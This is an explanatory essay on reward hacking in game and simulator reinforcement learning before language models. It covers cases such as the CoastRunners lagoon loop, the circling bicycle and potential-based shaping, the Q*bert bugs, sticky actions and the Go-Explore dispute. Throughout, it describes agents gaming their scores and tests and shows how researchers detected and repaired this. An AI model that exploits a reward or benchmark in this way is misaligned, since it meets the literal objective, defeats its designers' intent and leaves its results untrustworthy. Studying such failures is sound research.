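# Exploits and repairs in game-playing and simulated reinforcement learning before language models

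## How a learning agent exploits its task and what researchers can change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions in a task, receives numerical scores for the results, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that scored higher. Sometimes the scores rise and the agent still fails at the task. In a boat racing game, for example, an agent can learn to collect bonus points indefinitely and never cross the finish line. Researchers call such behaviour an exploit, and the general problem reward hacking or specification gaming. The essay *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which accompanied DeepMind's list of around 60 examples, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

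Many of the best-known exploits date from about 1998 to 2021, before this kind of training was used mainly on language models, and they come largely from video games and physics simulators. The people who found them often changed the scoring, the simulator or the rules of the test, and then trained again. A change meant to stop an exploit is called a repair, or patch.

### The learning loop

An agent's environment is everything outside it, including the game or simulator, its rules, and the code that connects it to the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes the present situation (such as the pixels on a screen or the angles of a robot's joints), and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement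 learning, writes this sequence as S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on, with S for states, A for actions and R for rewards.

The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, usually a neural network. The rule that turns events in the task into rewards is the reward function, and in most of this work people write it by hand. Games divide naturally into episodes: one attempt, from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. In the simplest case the quantity to maximise is the plain sum of the rewards in an episode,

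G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

where T is the last step. Researchers call G the return. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy, a little at a time, in whatever direction seems to make the expected return larger.

The algorithm works only with states, actions and numerical rewards, and has no access to the designers' intentions. If an unintended policy has a higher return than the intended one, the algorithm ranks it as better because return is its only measure. Irpan, a researcher in the field, observed in the critical essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that anything that earns a reward of +1 counts as good, even when it earns it for the wrong reasons. Amodei and colleagues made the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), writing that for the agent, an exploit "is not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

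The textbook advice is to reward an agent only for what its designers want. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because one that earns reward for taking pieces may find ways to take pieces and lose the game. But an untrained agent may never win, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carrying it back to the surface, which is easy to detect but almost never happens. So researchers commonly train on the game's score, which rises when an agent kills monsters, collects gold and descends through the levels. Extra reward for progress is called a shaping reward, and it replaces the true goal with a stand-in. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reports that many of the high-scoring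 agents at a 2021 NetHack competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there over and over.

A more careful designer could do better, but theory limits how much. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all policies (including those that pick actions at random with fixed probabilities), this is possible only if one of the two reward functions is constant. A constant reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it is useless for training. Because the theorem concerns only which policies exist, whether a given training run will ever reach a harmful one is an empirical question, and many imperfect stand-ins work well enough.

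### From a rising score to a repair, and round again

In a typical project, the team writes a reward function, starts training and plots the average return per episode, which rises. At some point somebody watches the agent and sees it doing something absurd. The team works out which rule or bug rewards this behavior, changes something and retrains. The return rises again, but somebody still has to watch the agent, because the repair removed only one way to get high reward and training will find another if one is within reach.

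Irpan retells a story from a researcher's talk in which fixing one exploit led to another. A simulated robot hand was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and the reward measured how far the nail went into the hole. The hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained, and the new policy picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. Irpan says that the story is secondhand and that he had seen no video, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. It is plausible, though, because each reward term covered one visible part of hammering and neither covered swinging the hammer.

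Watching the agent play is the most important step here, because an exploit raises the score just as real skill does. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, the rewards were rising and the team believed training was going to plan until it "looked at the behaviors".

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game River Raid) and constructed nine flawed stand-ins. They trained agents on the stand-ins and evaluated them on the true rewards, while varying network size and other factors. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some threshold. One traffic task had short commutes as its true goal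 and high average speed as its stand-in. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway by slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp, which stranded its passengers but scored higher on average speed because the much more numerous cars on the highway kept moving fast.

Exploits appeared even when the stand-in reward was sensible. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues studied, it had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. The researchers could see the damage only because they had a second measure that was not used in training. An ordinary project can sometimes add one easily, for instance by counting finished races alongside points scored. When the true goal can't be written down, a person has to watch what the agent does. The result on network size also suggests that a repair that works for a small network may not work for a large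 one.

An agent can also behave absurdly without exploiting a flaw in its task. Irpan regarded exploits as the exception and thought agents much more often get stuck on a poor solution because they stop exploring too soon. In his example, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for forward speed learned to flip onto its back and push itself along, although running properly would have earned more reward. If an agent earns more than the intended solution would, it has found a flaw in the task, but if it earns less, it may need better exploration rather than a new reward function.

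### A boat race in numbers

An invented example, loosely modelled on the real boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), shows how a repair can work and later stop working. A boat has up to 200 steps per episode. Crossing the finish line earns 100 points and ends the episode. Right beside the start lies a side channel with targets that reappear after the boat hits them, and one loop past the targets takes ten steps and earns 15 points. The current lets boats into the channel and not out again, so a boat that loops cannot also finish. (Without that condition the best plan would be to loop for most of the episode and finish at the last moment, and the sums below would be wrong.)

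In 200 steps the boat can complete 20 loops worth 15 points each, for a total of 300 points, while finishing earns only 100. Training will therefore favour looping if the agent discovers it.

The obvious repair is to raise the reward for finishing to 500, but this works only while episodes are too short for looping to earn more than that. Looping still earns 300, so the boat now races and the repair appears to have worked. If another researcher later lengthens the episodes to 400 steps, perhaps to make room for a longer course, the boat can complete 40 loops and earn 600. The exploit then returns even though the reward function hasn't changed since the repair.

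Looping earns 1.5 points per step, so a boat that loops for an episode of T steps earns about 1.5T points. This exceeds a finishing reward of F whenever T is greater than F/1.5, which is about 67 steps for the original 100 points and about 333 steps for 500. A larger finishing reward raises this threshold but does not remove the loop. If the targets do not reappear, the side channel yields 15 points only once, and the original 100 points are enough to make finishing the better option at any episode length.

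| Rules | Finishing pays | Looping pays | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 200 steps | 100 | 300 | Loop |
| Finishing reward raised to 500, 200 steps | 500 | 300 | Finish |
| Finishing reward raised to 500, 400 steps | 500 | 600 | Loop |
| Original reward, targets do not reappear | 100 | 15 | Finish |

Even the last repair removes only this loop. If a gap in a wall lets the boat reach the finish line without going round the course, the boat still earns 100 points.

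Even experts can make the kind of mistake that leads someone to compare rewards of 15 and 100 and conclude that finishing must win. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to keep the agent fed for as many steps as possible, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The researchers found that 53% of the practitioners wrote reward functions whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. They attributed this partly to a habit of treating reward as a grade for each separate moment, when the algorithm adds the grades up over time. They also found that 68% fitted their reward functions too closely to the algorithm or settings they had chosen. The boat's 500-point bonus had a similar problem,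 since it worked for 200 steps but was useless for 400.

### What researchers can change

Raising the finishing bonus changes the reward, and making the targets disappear for good changes the environment. Researchers can also change what the agent observes, for example by withholding information that makes the exploit possible. In experiments where a person watches the agent and supplies the reward, researchers can change what that person sees, since someone with a poor camera angle may reward behavior that only looks successful.

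Researchers can also leave training as it is and change how they test the agent. In the invented boat race, officials could rank agents by finishing time instead of points. This would expose the looping boat, but an agent trained on points will still learn to loop.

A team can also give up on fixing an exploit and either remove the task from its benchmark or discard the agent. Irpan cites a 2017 project at the software company Salesforce that trained a text summariser directly on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. The model had the highest ROUGE score but wrote garbled summaries, and the company's researchers chose a different model.

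Finally, researchers can keep the exploit and report it as a finding. Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose of the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when the purpose is to compare learning algorithms on Atari games, it does not matter whether a high score came through a loophole. The exploit is even a good sign, since the algorithm found a new way to reach the objective. But an exploit is a fault if the purpose is to build a robot that stacks blocks. They add that nobody has an objective way to tell which unexpected solutions are good and which are bad.

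Dharna and colleagues start from roughly the rule that flaws in the reward call for a new reward and flaws in the environment call for a new environment. They then call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together define the task. In River Raid, for example, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. Fixing the bug would stop this, and rewarding distance flown presumably would too.

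In a later case, from 2024, a programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* with a reward for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent quickly left the first room but then stayed at a spot in the starting town where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new images. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on to the rest of the map. Freezing the animations or replacing the raw pixels with a list of the objects on screen would also have removed this steady supply of novelty. Dharna and colleagues suspect, though, that an agent given such a list might find some other endless source of novelty in it.

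### Why games and simulators

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts, and games and simulators make that practical. Irpan calculated that one of the more efficient Atari agents of 2017 needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach typical human performance on games that people pick up in minutes. Computers can run many games faster than real time, and an emulator (software that imitates an old console) can return to the starting state as often as the experiment requires. A simulated robot can also fall over a million times without damaging any equipment.

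Games and simulators also make rewards easy to write. An Atari game comes with a score that every laboratory can use, and a physics engine, the software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide, tracks the exact position of every object. Both conveniences can also cause problems. The score was designed to entertain human players, who already know that the aim of a boat race is to finish, and a physics engine only approximates real mechanics. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designers had made a false assumption about the simulated physics, probably without realizing they had made one.

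## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem that followed

In 1998 a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles, though not because of a flaw in the simulated physics. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. They used one neural network for balancing and another for steering. An untrained agent steering at random has almost no chance of riding that far, so they added a shaping reward for progress towards the goal.

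The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's slides for a University of Toronto course, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote the researchers' explanation that the agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal but not penalised for moving away. It therefore earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it nearer to the goal and lost none on the other half.

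Suppose each metre of approach earned one point. On a circle of radius 50 metres around the start, the bicycle's distance from the goal varies between 950 and 1,050 metres, so each lap includes 100 metres of approach and earns 100 points. Ten laps earn as much shaping reward as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

Randløv and Alstrøm reported in their paper that the failure happened in their "first experiments" and that the agent went on to learn the whole task. Their diagnosis also points to the cure, which is to penalize the agent for driving away from the goal. It took a more general treatment to address how large the penalty should be and whether it could do harm of its own.

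A year later, at the same conference, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) discussed the bicycle in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, together with a similar failure in robot soccer, where a robot earned extra reward for touching the ball. The reward seems reasonable because a team has to reach the ball before it can score, but touches are much easier to get than goals. If the reward for enough touches outweighs the reward for a goal, the robot does best by staying at the ball and touching it repeatedly. In both cases the agent could return to an earlier situation and collect the same reward again.

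### Rewarding the difference between two positions

The 1999 repair starts by giving every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. A state that looks closer to success gets a higher potential. The shaping reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward t steps from now the weight γᵗ. When γ = 1, there is no discounting, so the return is the sum of the rewards and the shaping reward is the new potential minus the old one. The agent receives F in addition to the task's own reward, which is unchanged.

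For the bicycle, an obvious potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 1, a bicycle that starts 100 metres out has Φ = −100. It rides 5 metres closer, to Φ = −95, and receives −95 − (−100) = +5. Then it curves back to where it began and receives −100 − (−95) = −5, so the new reward for the lap totals 0. The old reward would have given +5 for the first half of the lap and nothing for the second, a total of 5 points per lap.

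| Ride, starting 100 metres from the goal | Old shaping reward | Potential-based shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| One lap, back to the start | 5 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal | 100 | 100 |
| 40 laps, then to the goal | 300 | 100 |

The last row shows a less obvious fault in the old reward. Even a bicycle that eventually arrives would earn more by circling first, and someone who only counted arrivals might not notice.

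The cancellation works for a path of any shape. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the shaping rewards with γ = 1 add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle of the sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the two end terms remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. A closed loop starts and ends in the same state, so its total is zero.

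Klassen's slides contain a small example that includes the task's own reward. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move forward or back loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. A shaping reward then adds 3 points for every forward move. One step forward now gains 2 points and one step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point per round trip, and with no discounting and no time limit the total eventually exceeds 100. If the shaping reward instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a forward move still gains 2 points, but a backward move loses 4. The round trip then loses 2 points, the same as without the shaping reward.

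Discounting complicates the picture slightly. The γ in front of Φ(s′) is there so that neighbouring terms still cancel when later rewards count for less, and the general result, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out in full, is

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Under this scheme, a loop is guaranteed to earn no net shaping reward only when γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, a bicycle that stays 1,000 metres from the goal earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points of shaping reward at every step. This does not bring back the old exploit, because 10 points per step for ever, discounted at 0.99, are worth 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points, and a bicycle that rides to the goal, where Φ = 0, also collects shaping rewards worth exactly 1,000. The task's own reward therefore decides between them.

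### What the theorem proves

The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning tasks, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The first half of the theorem guarantees that if the shaping reward is a difference of potentials, the shaped task and the original task have the same best policies.

The reason is that if the process runs forever, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the sum above shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). That number depends only on where the agent starts, not on what it does afterwards. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) expresses this as a change in the value of taking action a in state s, and acting as well as possible from then on, from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). If turning left was worth 8 and turning right 5, and the state's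 potential is 3, the values become 5 and 2, so left is still better by the same margin. The argument fails if the potential also depends on the action, because each action's value then shifts by a different amount, and the agent has to correct for the shift when it chooses.

Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best possible return in the shaped task also falls 2 points short in the original. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact best policy. The identity also means that potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues therefore doesn't apply here, since it rules out safe stand-in rewards that rank policies differently from the true reward.

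The second half of the theorem, the converse, concerns shaping rewards that are not differences of potentials. Ng and colleagues showed that any such reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task, meaning that someone can construct a task in which it makes a wrong policy the best one. The reward can still be harmless in a particular task. In Klassen's row of four positions, a bonus of half a point for each forward move is not potential-based, but it does no harm because a round trip costs 2 points and earns back only half a point. This depends on the cost of moving. If a colleague later removes that cost, going back and forth becomes profitable, much as the boat's loop became profitable again when the episodes grew longer. A potential-based reward stays safe through such changes, which is its main advantage over a hand-tuned penalty.

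With γ = 1, the proof needs further assumptions. There must be a single final state that the agent can never leave and where it earns no more reward. Every policy must eventually reach that state, and the potential there must be zero. These conditions caused trouble later.

### Episodes that end in different places

Real training runs often break that assumption without anyone mentioning it. An episode may stop when the bicycle falls, when it arrives or when time runs out, and these endings leave it in different states with different potentials. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the formula for the shaped return then depends on the agent's final state, and therefore on its actions.

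Grześ gives an example in which an agent is one step from two possible endings, in a state with potential 0. The first ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but shaping changes the rewards to 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and practically every project uses a discount factor far above that. Grześ chose bad potentials deliberately, but the guarantee was supposed to hold for any potential.

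Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move. The 2017 paper acknowledges that this does not work, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier, in the states just before the end. What does work is treating the potential as zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends because of a time limit. That state keeps its usual potential in any episode that only passes through it.

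Suppose time runs out when a circling bicycle is 100 metres from the goal. Its potential jumps from −100 to 0 on the last step, so it receives 100 points. This looks like a reward for failing, but a bicycle that rode straight to the goal also received 100 points of shaping reward. The final points make the shaping total the same for both, so only the task's own reward distinguishes success from failure. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and since nothing follows the last step, any potential left there would stay in the return and bias it.

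Instead of setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves it unchanged. This form of shaping can change the best policy, so the method relies on the rest of its training procedure to recover the original one.

The 1999 proof also assumes the potential is a fixed function of the state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that in current systems the guidance often changes during training, as value estimates improve or novelty wears off. Grześ notes that potentials that change over time can still be safe under fairly mild conditions. Novelty rewards, like the one that kept Whidden's *Pokémon Red* agent watching animated water, are harder to handle this way because they depend on everything the agent has seen. *Potential-Based Intrinsic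 Motivation* (2024) extends the method to such rewards by letting the potential depend on any set of variables, including the training history.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem guarantees that shaping rewards with a potential doesn't change which policy is best. Whether training finds that policy any sooner depends on how well the potential reflects the task. A potential that is zero everywhere, for example, is safe but doesn't help. The ideal potential of a state would be the best return the agent can get from there, but anyone who knew this for every state would already have solved the task, so designers have to estimate it.

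Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this in a square grid where the agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner and every step costs 1 point. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. From most squares, an agent heading for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, and the expected cost of the remaining journey is roughly the distance divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues used the negative of that cost as the potential, so a square ten moves from the goal has Φ = −12.5. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected. In its abstract, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can reduce learning time substantially.

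Grids are an easy case, though. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the method with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot, a far more complex system, and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to changes in their size. This fits the algebra, since doubling a potential doubles both the gain and the loss around a loop, so they still cancel, while doubling an ordinary bonus can make the loop worthwhile.

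A poor potential can also slow training. If a lake lies between the bicycle and the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance penalizes the agent for the first part of the only route there. Riding round the lake is still the best policy, because rewards on the far side offset the penalty, but an agent that has not yet been there may take a long time to learn this. Better algorithms sometimes make shaping unnecessary. About twenty years after the circling bicycle, other researchers trained a single agent to balance and steer to the target without a shaping reward.

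### Faults outside the theorem's reach

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for the task's own reward, whether or not the designers wanted that policy. In the invented boat race, the game's own score gave 300 points for looping for 200 steps and 100 for finishing. Suppose a designer adds a potential equal to minus the distance to the finish line, with the start at −50, and correctly sets the final potential to zero. Both boats gain 50 points, so looping is still the best policy, with 350 points against 150. A shaping reward that stopped the loop would have to change the best policy, which the method is designed to prevent.

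Potential-based shaping also would not have solved the problem in Irpan's secondhand story of the robot hand that threw its hammer. A potential-based bonus for picking up the hammer would give the hand some points when it took hold and take them back when it let go, so the hand would have no reason to pick up the hammer just for the bonus. But it could still earn the original reward, which was for the depth of the nail, by punching the nail in. The designers needed to change the task's own reward by defining success differently.

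The theorem doesn't cover simulator bugs either. If a gap in the simulated ground carries the bicycle straight to the goal, the bicycle is at the goal according to both the state and its potential. A potential also doesn't help when a person supplies the task's own reward and misjudges what the agent is doing, because shaping then preserves whatever policy best earns the mistaken approval. Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee holds only for bonuses based on a potential, and researchers went on writing ordinary ones, such as a reward for damage in StarCraft that failed as a shaping reward.

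Randløv and Alstrøm's account of the circles helps a reader who is training a bicycle or who can see the likeness to another task. Ng and colleagues, by contrast, published their repair as a formula, with a proof and the conditions under which the proof holds, so a researcher with a different task could check a proposed bonus before training anything. They also traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that did not have the required form. Other researchers could check the repair itself, and Grześ located the trouble with episode endings by writing out the sum and finding a term that did not cancel.

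## Boat racing and Atari games: faulty scores, game glitches and changed test rules

Potential-based shaping protects a task's own reward from badly chosen bonuses, but in the boat-racing game CoastRunners the game's own score was faulty. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and are not directly rewarded for progress around the course. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

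The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, add that nobody could score as much by completing the course normally.

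Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. An agent could imitate recordings of people playing, since nearly all players try to finish the race. A person could judge the agent's episodes or share control with it, and they thought a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward function from them, which would probably favour finishing. They warned, however, that an agent trained on games with small penalties for driving off the road might treat doing so as unimportant where the stakes are higher. They did not report trying any of these remedies on CoastRunners or retraining the agent.

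CoastRunners is a web game, though people sometimes take it for an Atari game. OpenAI ran it through Universe, its software for training and measuring agents, and the post never mentions Atari. The test rules that Atari researchers worked out in the following years did not apply to CoastRunners.

*Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That is fair if the true task is to finish quickly. But Clark and Amodei mention no reward for finishing, so someone would have had to write that main reward before replacing the target reward with a safe shaping reward.

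### Two exploits in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that uses only the score for a whole episode rather than individual rewards. Each round, it makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, tests each copy on one episode, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best. It found two exploits in Q*bert.

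In one of them, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for the kill are enough to earn a new one, so it can repeat the cycle. The loop relies on the game's normal scoring rules and needs no bug. The training set-up also helped, because the researchers let each episode run until all lives were gone so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. Many other projects ended a training episode at the first lost life, which would have stopped this loop after one kill.

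In the other exploit, the agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game does not advance to the second round. Instead, the platforms start to blink and the score climbs to nearly 1 million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues called this an in-game bug based on what they saw on the screen. They did not trace it in the game's code, and wrote that they did not know the cause. The diagnosis is still very plausible, because it is hard to see why a game would be designed to stay on a completed level. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had already mentioned in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, on the word of another researcher, that an agent can exploit bugs in Q*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

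Timing seems to matter. The researchers evaluated the same network 30 times, varying the start of the game by up to 30 idle steps, and in 22 of the runs it failed to trigger the bug and scored low. Their results table gives the best of three training runs on Q*bert a mean of 263,242 points and a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight games of around 980,000 points and 22 of a few thousand would produce about those figures, so no game scored close to the mean. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

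Chrabaszcz and colleagues published videos of both behaviours, listed the discovery of the bug as one of their paper's contributions, and reported no change to the game or the benchmark. This fits their purpose of comparing learning algorithms. They took the exploits as evidence that evolution strategies explore differently from standard reinforcement learning. But the score of 263,242 appears in the same table as the ordinary scores, so a reader who skips the text could mistake it for skill at Q*bert.

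### Memorised games and sticky actions

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs some 60 Atari 2600 games on an emulator called Stella. The console had no source of randomness, and neither did the original version of the suite. Each game started in the same state, and the same joystick movements always led to the same result. An agent could therefore do well without looking at the screen. It could start with any sequence of actions, change part of it, and keep the new version if the score went up, then repeat the process.

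Machado and colleagues tested a program that does this, called the Brute. It stores every history it has experienced in a tree, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier evaluation under different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Researchers wanted the suite to measure how well an agent responds to what it sees, but a memorised sequence earns points without responding to anything, even though the score and the game both work correctly.

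Their repair, sticky actions, acts between the agent and the game. When the agent chooses an action a, the environment executes

- a, with probability 1 − ς
- the action it executed one step earlier, with probability ς

and they set ς to 0.25. The draw happens afresh at every frame, so a new action arrives late by a third of a frame on average. A person holding a joystick is less precise than that. For a memorised sequence, though, small delays add up. If the sequence changes action ten times, all ten changes happen on time with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With a hundred changes the chance is less than one in a trillion. Once one delay has put a character in a slightly different place, the remaining moves may no longer fit.

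The researchers ran the Brute and two learning methods on five games with and without sticky actions. One of the learning methods was DQN, the neural-network agent that had made Atari a popular test in 2015.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
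| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beats DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without randomness, but loses to it on every game with sticky actions. Machado and colleagues concluded that only the Brute suffered substantially, which is roughly right, though the other learner, a simpler method called Sarsa(λ), also lost 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. They therefore did not quite achieve one of their aims, which was to make the games no harder for agents that do not rely on memorising. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning research, similarly reports that sticky actions usually lower the scores of both DQN and its stronger successor Rainbow, but that Rainbow stays ahead. The framework uses sticky actions by default.

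Researchers had already tried milder remedies, most commonly making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. This prevents a single fixed sequence of actions from working reliably, but the rest of the game remains deterministic, and in Freeway the idle steps have no effect. Machado and colleagues noted that programs like the Brute still do well under this rule.

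They also required that their repair leave the emulator untouched, since changing the dynamics of dozens of old games would be very hard. Machado and colleagues valued the Atari games partly because an outside party had made them, so researchers could not tilt the tasks towards their own methods, even unconsciously. Researchers who patched Q*bert and other games with exploitable bugs would lose some of that advantage.

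Sticky actions do not prevent loops like the one in CoastRunners, because the boat can still collect points in the lagoon when a turn of the wheel comes a frame late. Machado and colleagues acknowledged that an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would call the goal. They kept the score as their measure because everybody used it.

### The dispute over Go-Explore

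Most agents learn almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, because a player has to take hundreds of correct actions between rewards. On 26 November 2018 a team at Uber's AI laboratory announced that it had solved the game. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported a mean score of 35,410, compared with 11,347 for the best earlier algorithm. A second version of Go-Explore, which used hand-written code to read the character's position, room, level and keys from the screen, averaged 469,209.

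Go-Explore works in two phases. In the exploration phase, it keeps an archive of situations it has reached, treating two as the same if they look alike when shrunk to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels (or, in the second version, if position, room, level and keys match). It picks a situation, returns to it by loading the emulator's saved state, plays random actions for a while, and adds anything new to the archive. This phase uses no neural network and produces a list of joystick movements that works only if the game repeats itself exactly. In the second phase, a neural network learns to do as well as the recorded game under some randomness. Training starts near the end of the recording, and the starting point moves back as the network improves.

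The next day, Irpan (2018) made two main objections in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*. The Uber team had tested its agents only with random idle steps at the start, but compared them with a record set with sticky actions. Irpan thought this was bad but easy to fix by retraining the second phase with sticky actions and publishing the new numbers. He was more concerned that the exploration phase relied on a deterministic game that could be reset to any state, because rival agents had neither advantage.

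He gave the example of an archery range with two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other with a wide bullseye worth 50. Without wind, the best plan is to hit the tiny bullseye every time, so exploration will pass that plan to the second phase. If the second phase adds strong, unpredictable wind, the network has to learn a shot that nobody can make reliably, when it should aim at the wide bullseye.

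Lehman and colleagues responded in two notes added to the announcement. On 3 December they explained that they had followed the older convention and had not known of a shift towards sticky actions. When they tested the existing networks with sticky actions, mean scores fell by 45% for the plain version and 85% for the one with hand-written features, but both were still above the old record. By 12 December they had retrained the networks with sticky actions and recovered most of the loss in the plain version, but only part of it in the other.

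| Montezuma's Revenge, mean score | Randomness in training | Randomness in the test | Plain version | With hand-written features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | Second phase only, idle starts | Idle starts | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| 3 December 2018 | Same networks | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| 12 December 2018 | Second phase only, sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
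| January 2019 paper | Second phase only, both kinds | Both kinds | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| 2020 preprint, resets allowed | Second phase only, sticky actions | Sticky actions | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| 2020 preprint, no resets | Throughout | Sticky actions | not tested | 97,728 |

The team continued to defend training without randomness. It argued that people will train most robots and other real systems in simulators, that simulators can be made deterministic, and that only the finished policy has to cope with randomness. It proposed two versions of the benchmark, one with randomness only in testing and one with randomness in training as well, and acknowledged that it had no result on the second, stricter version.

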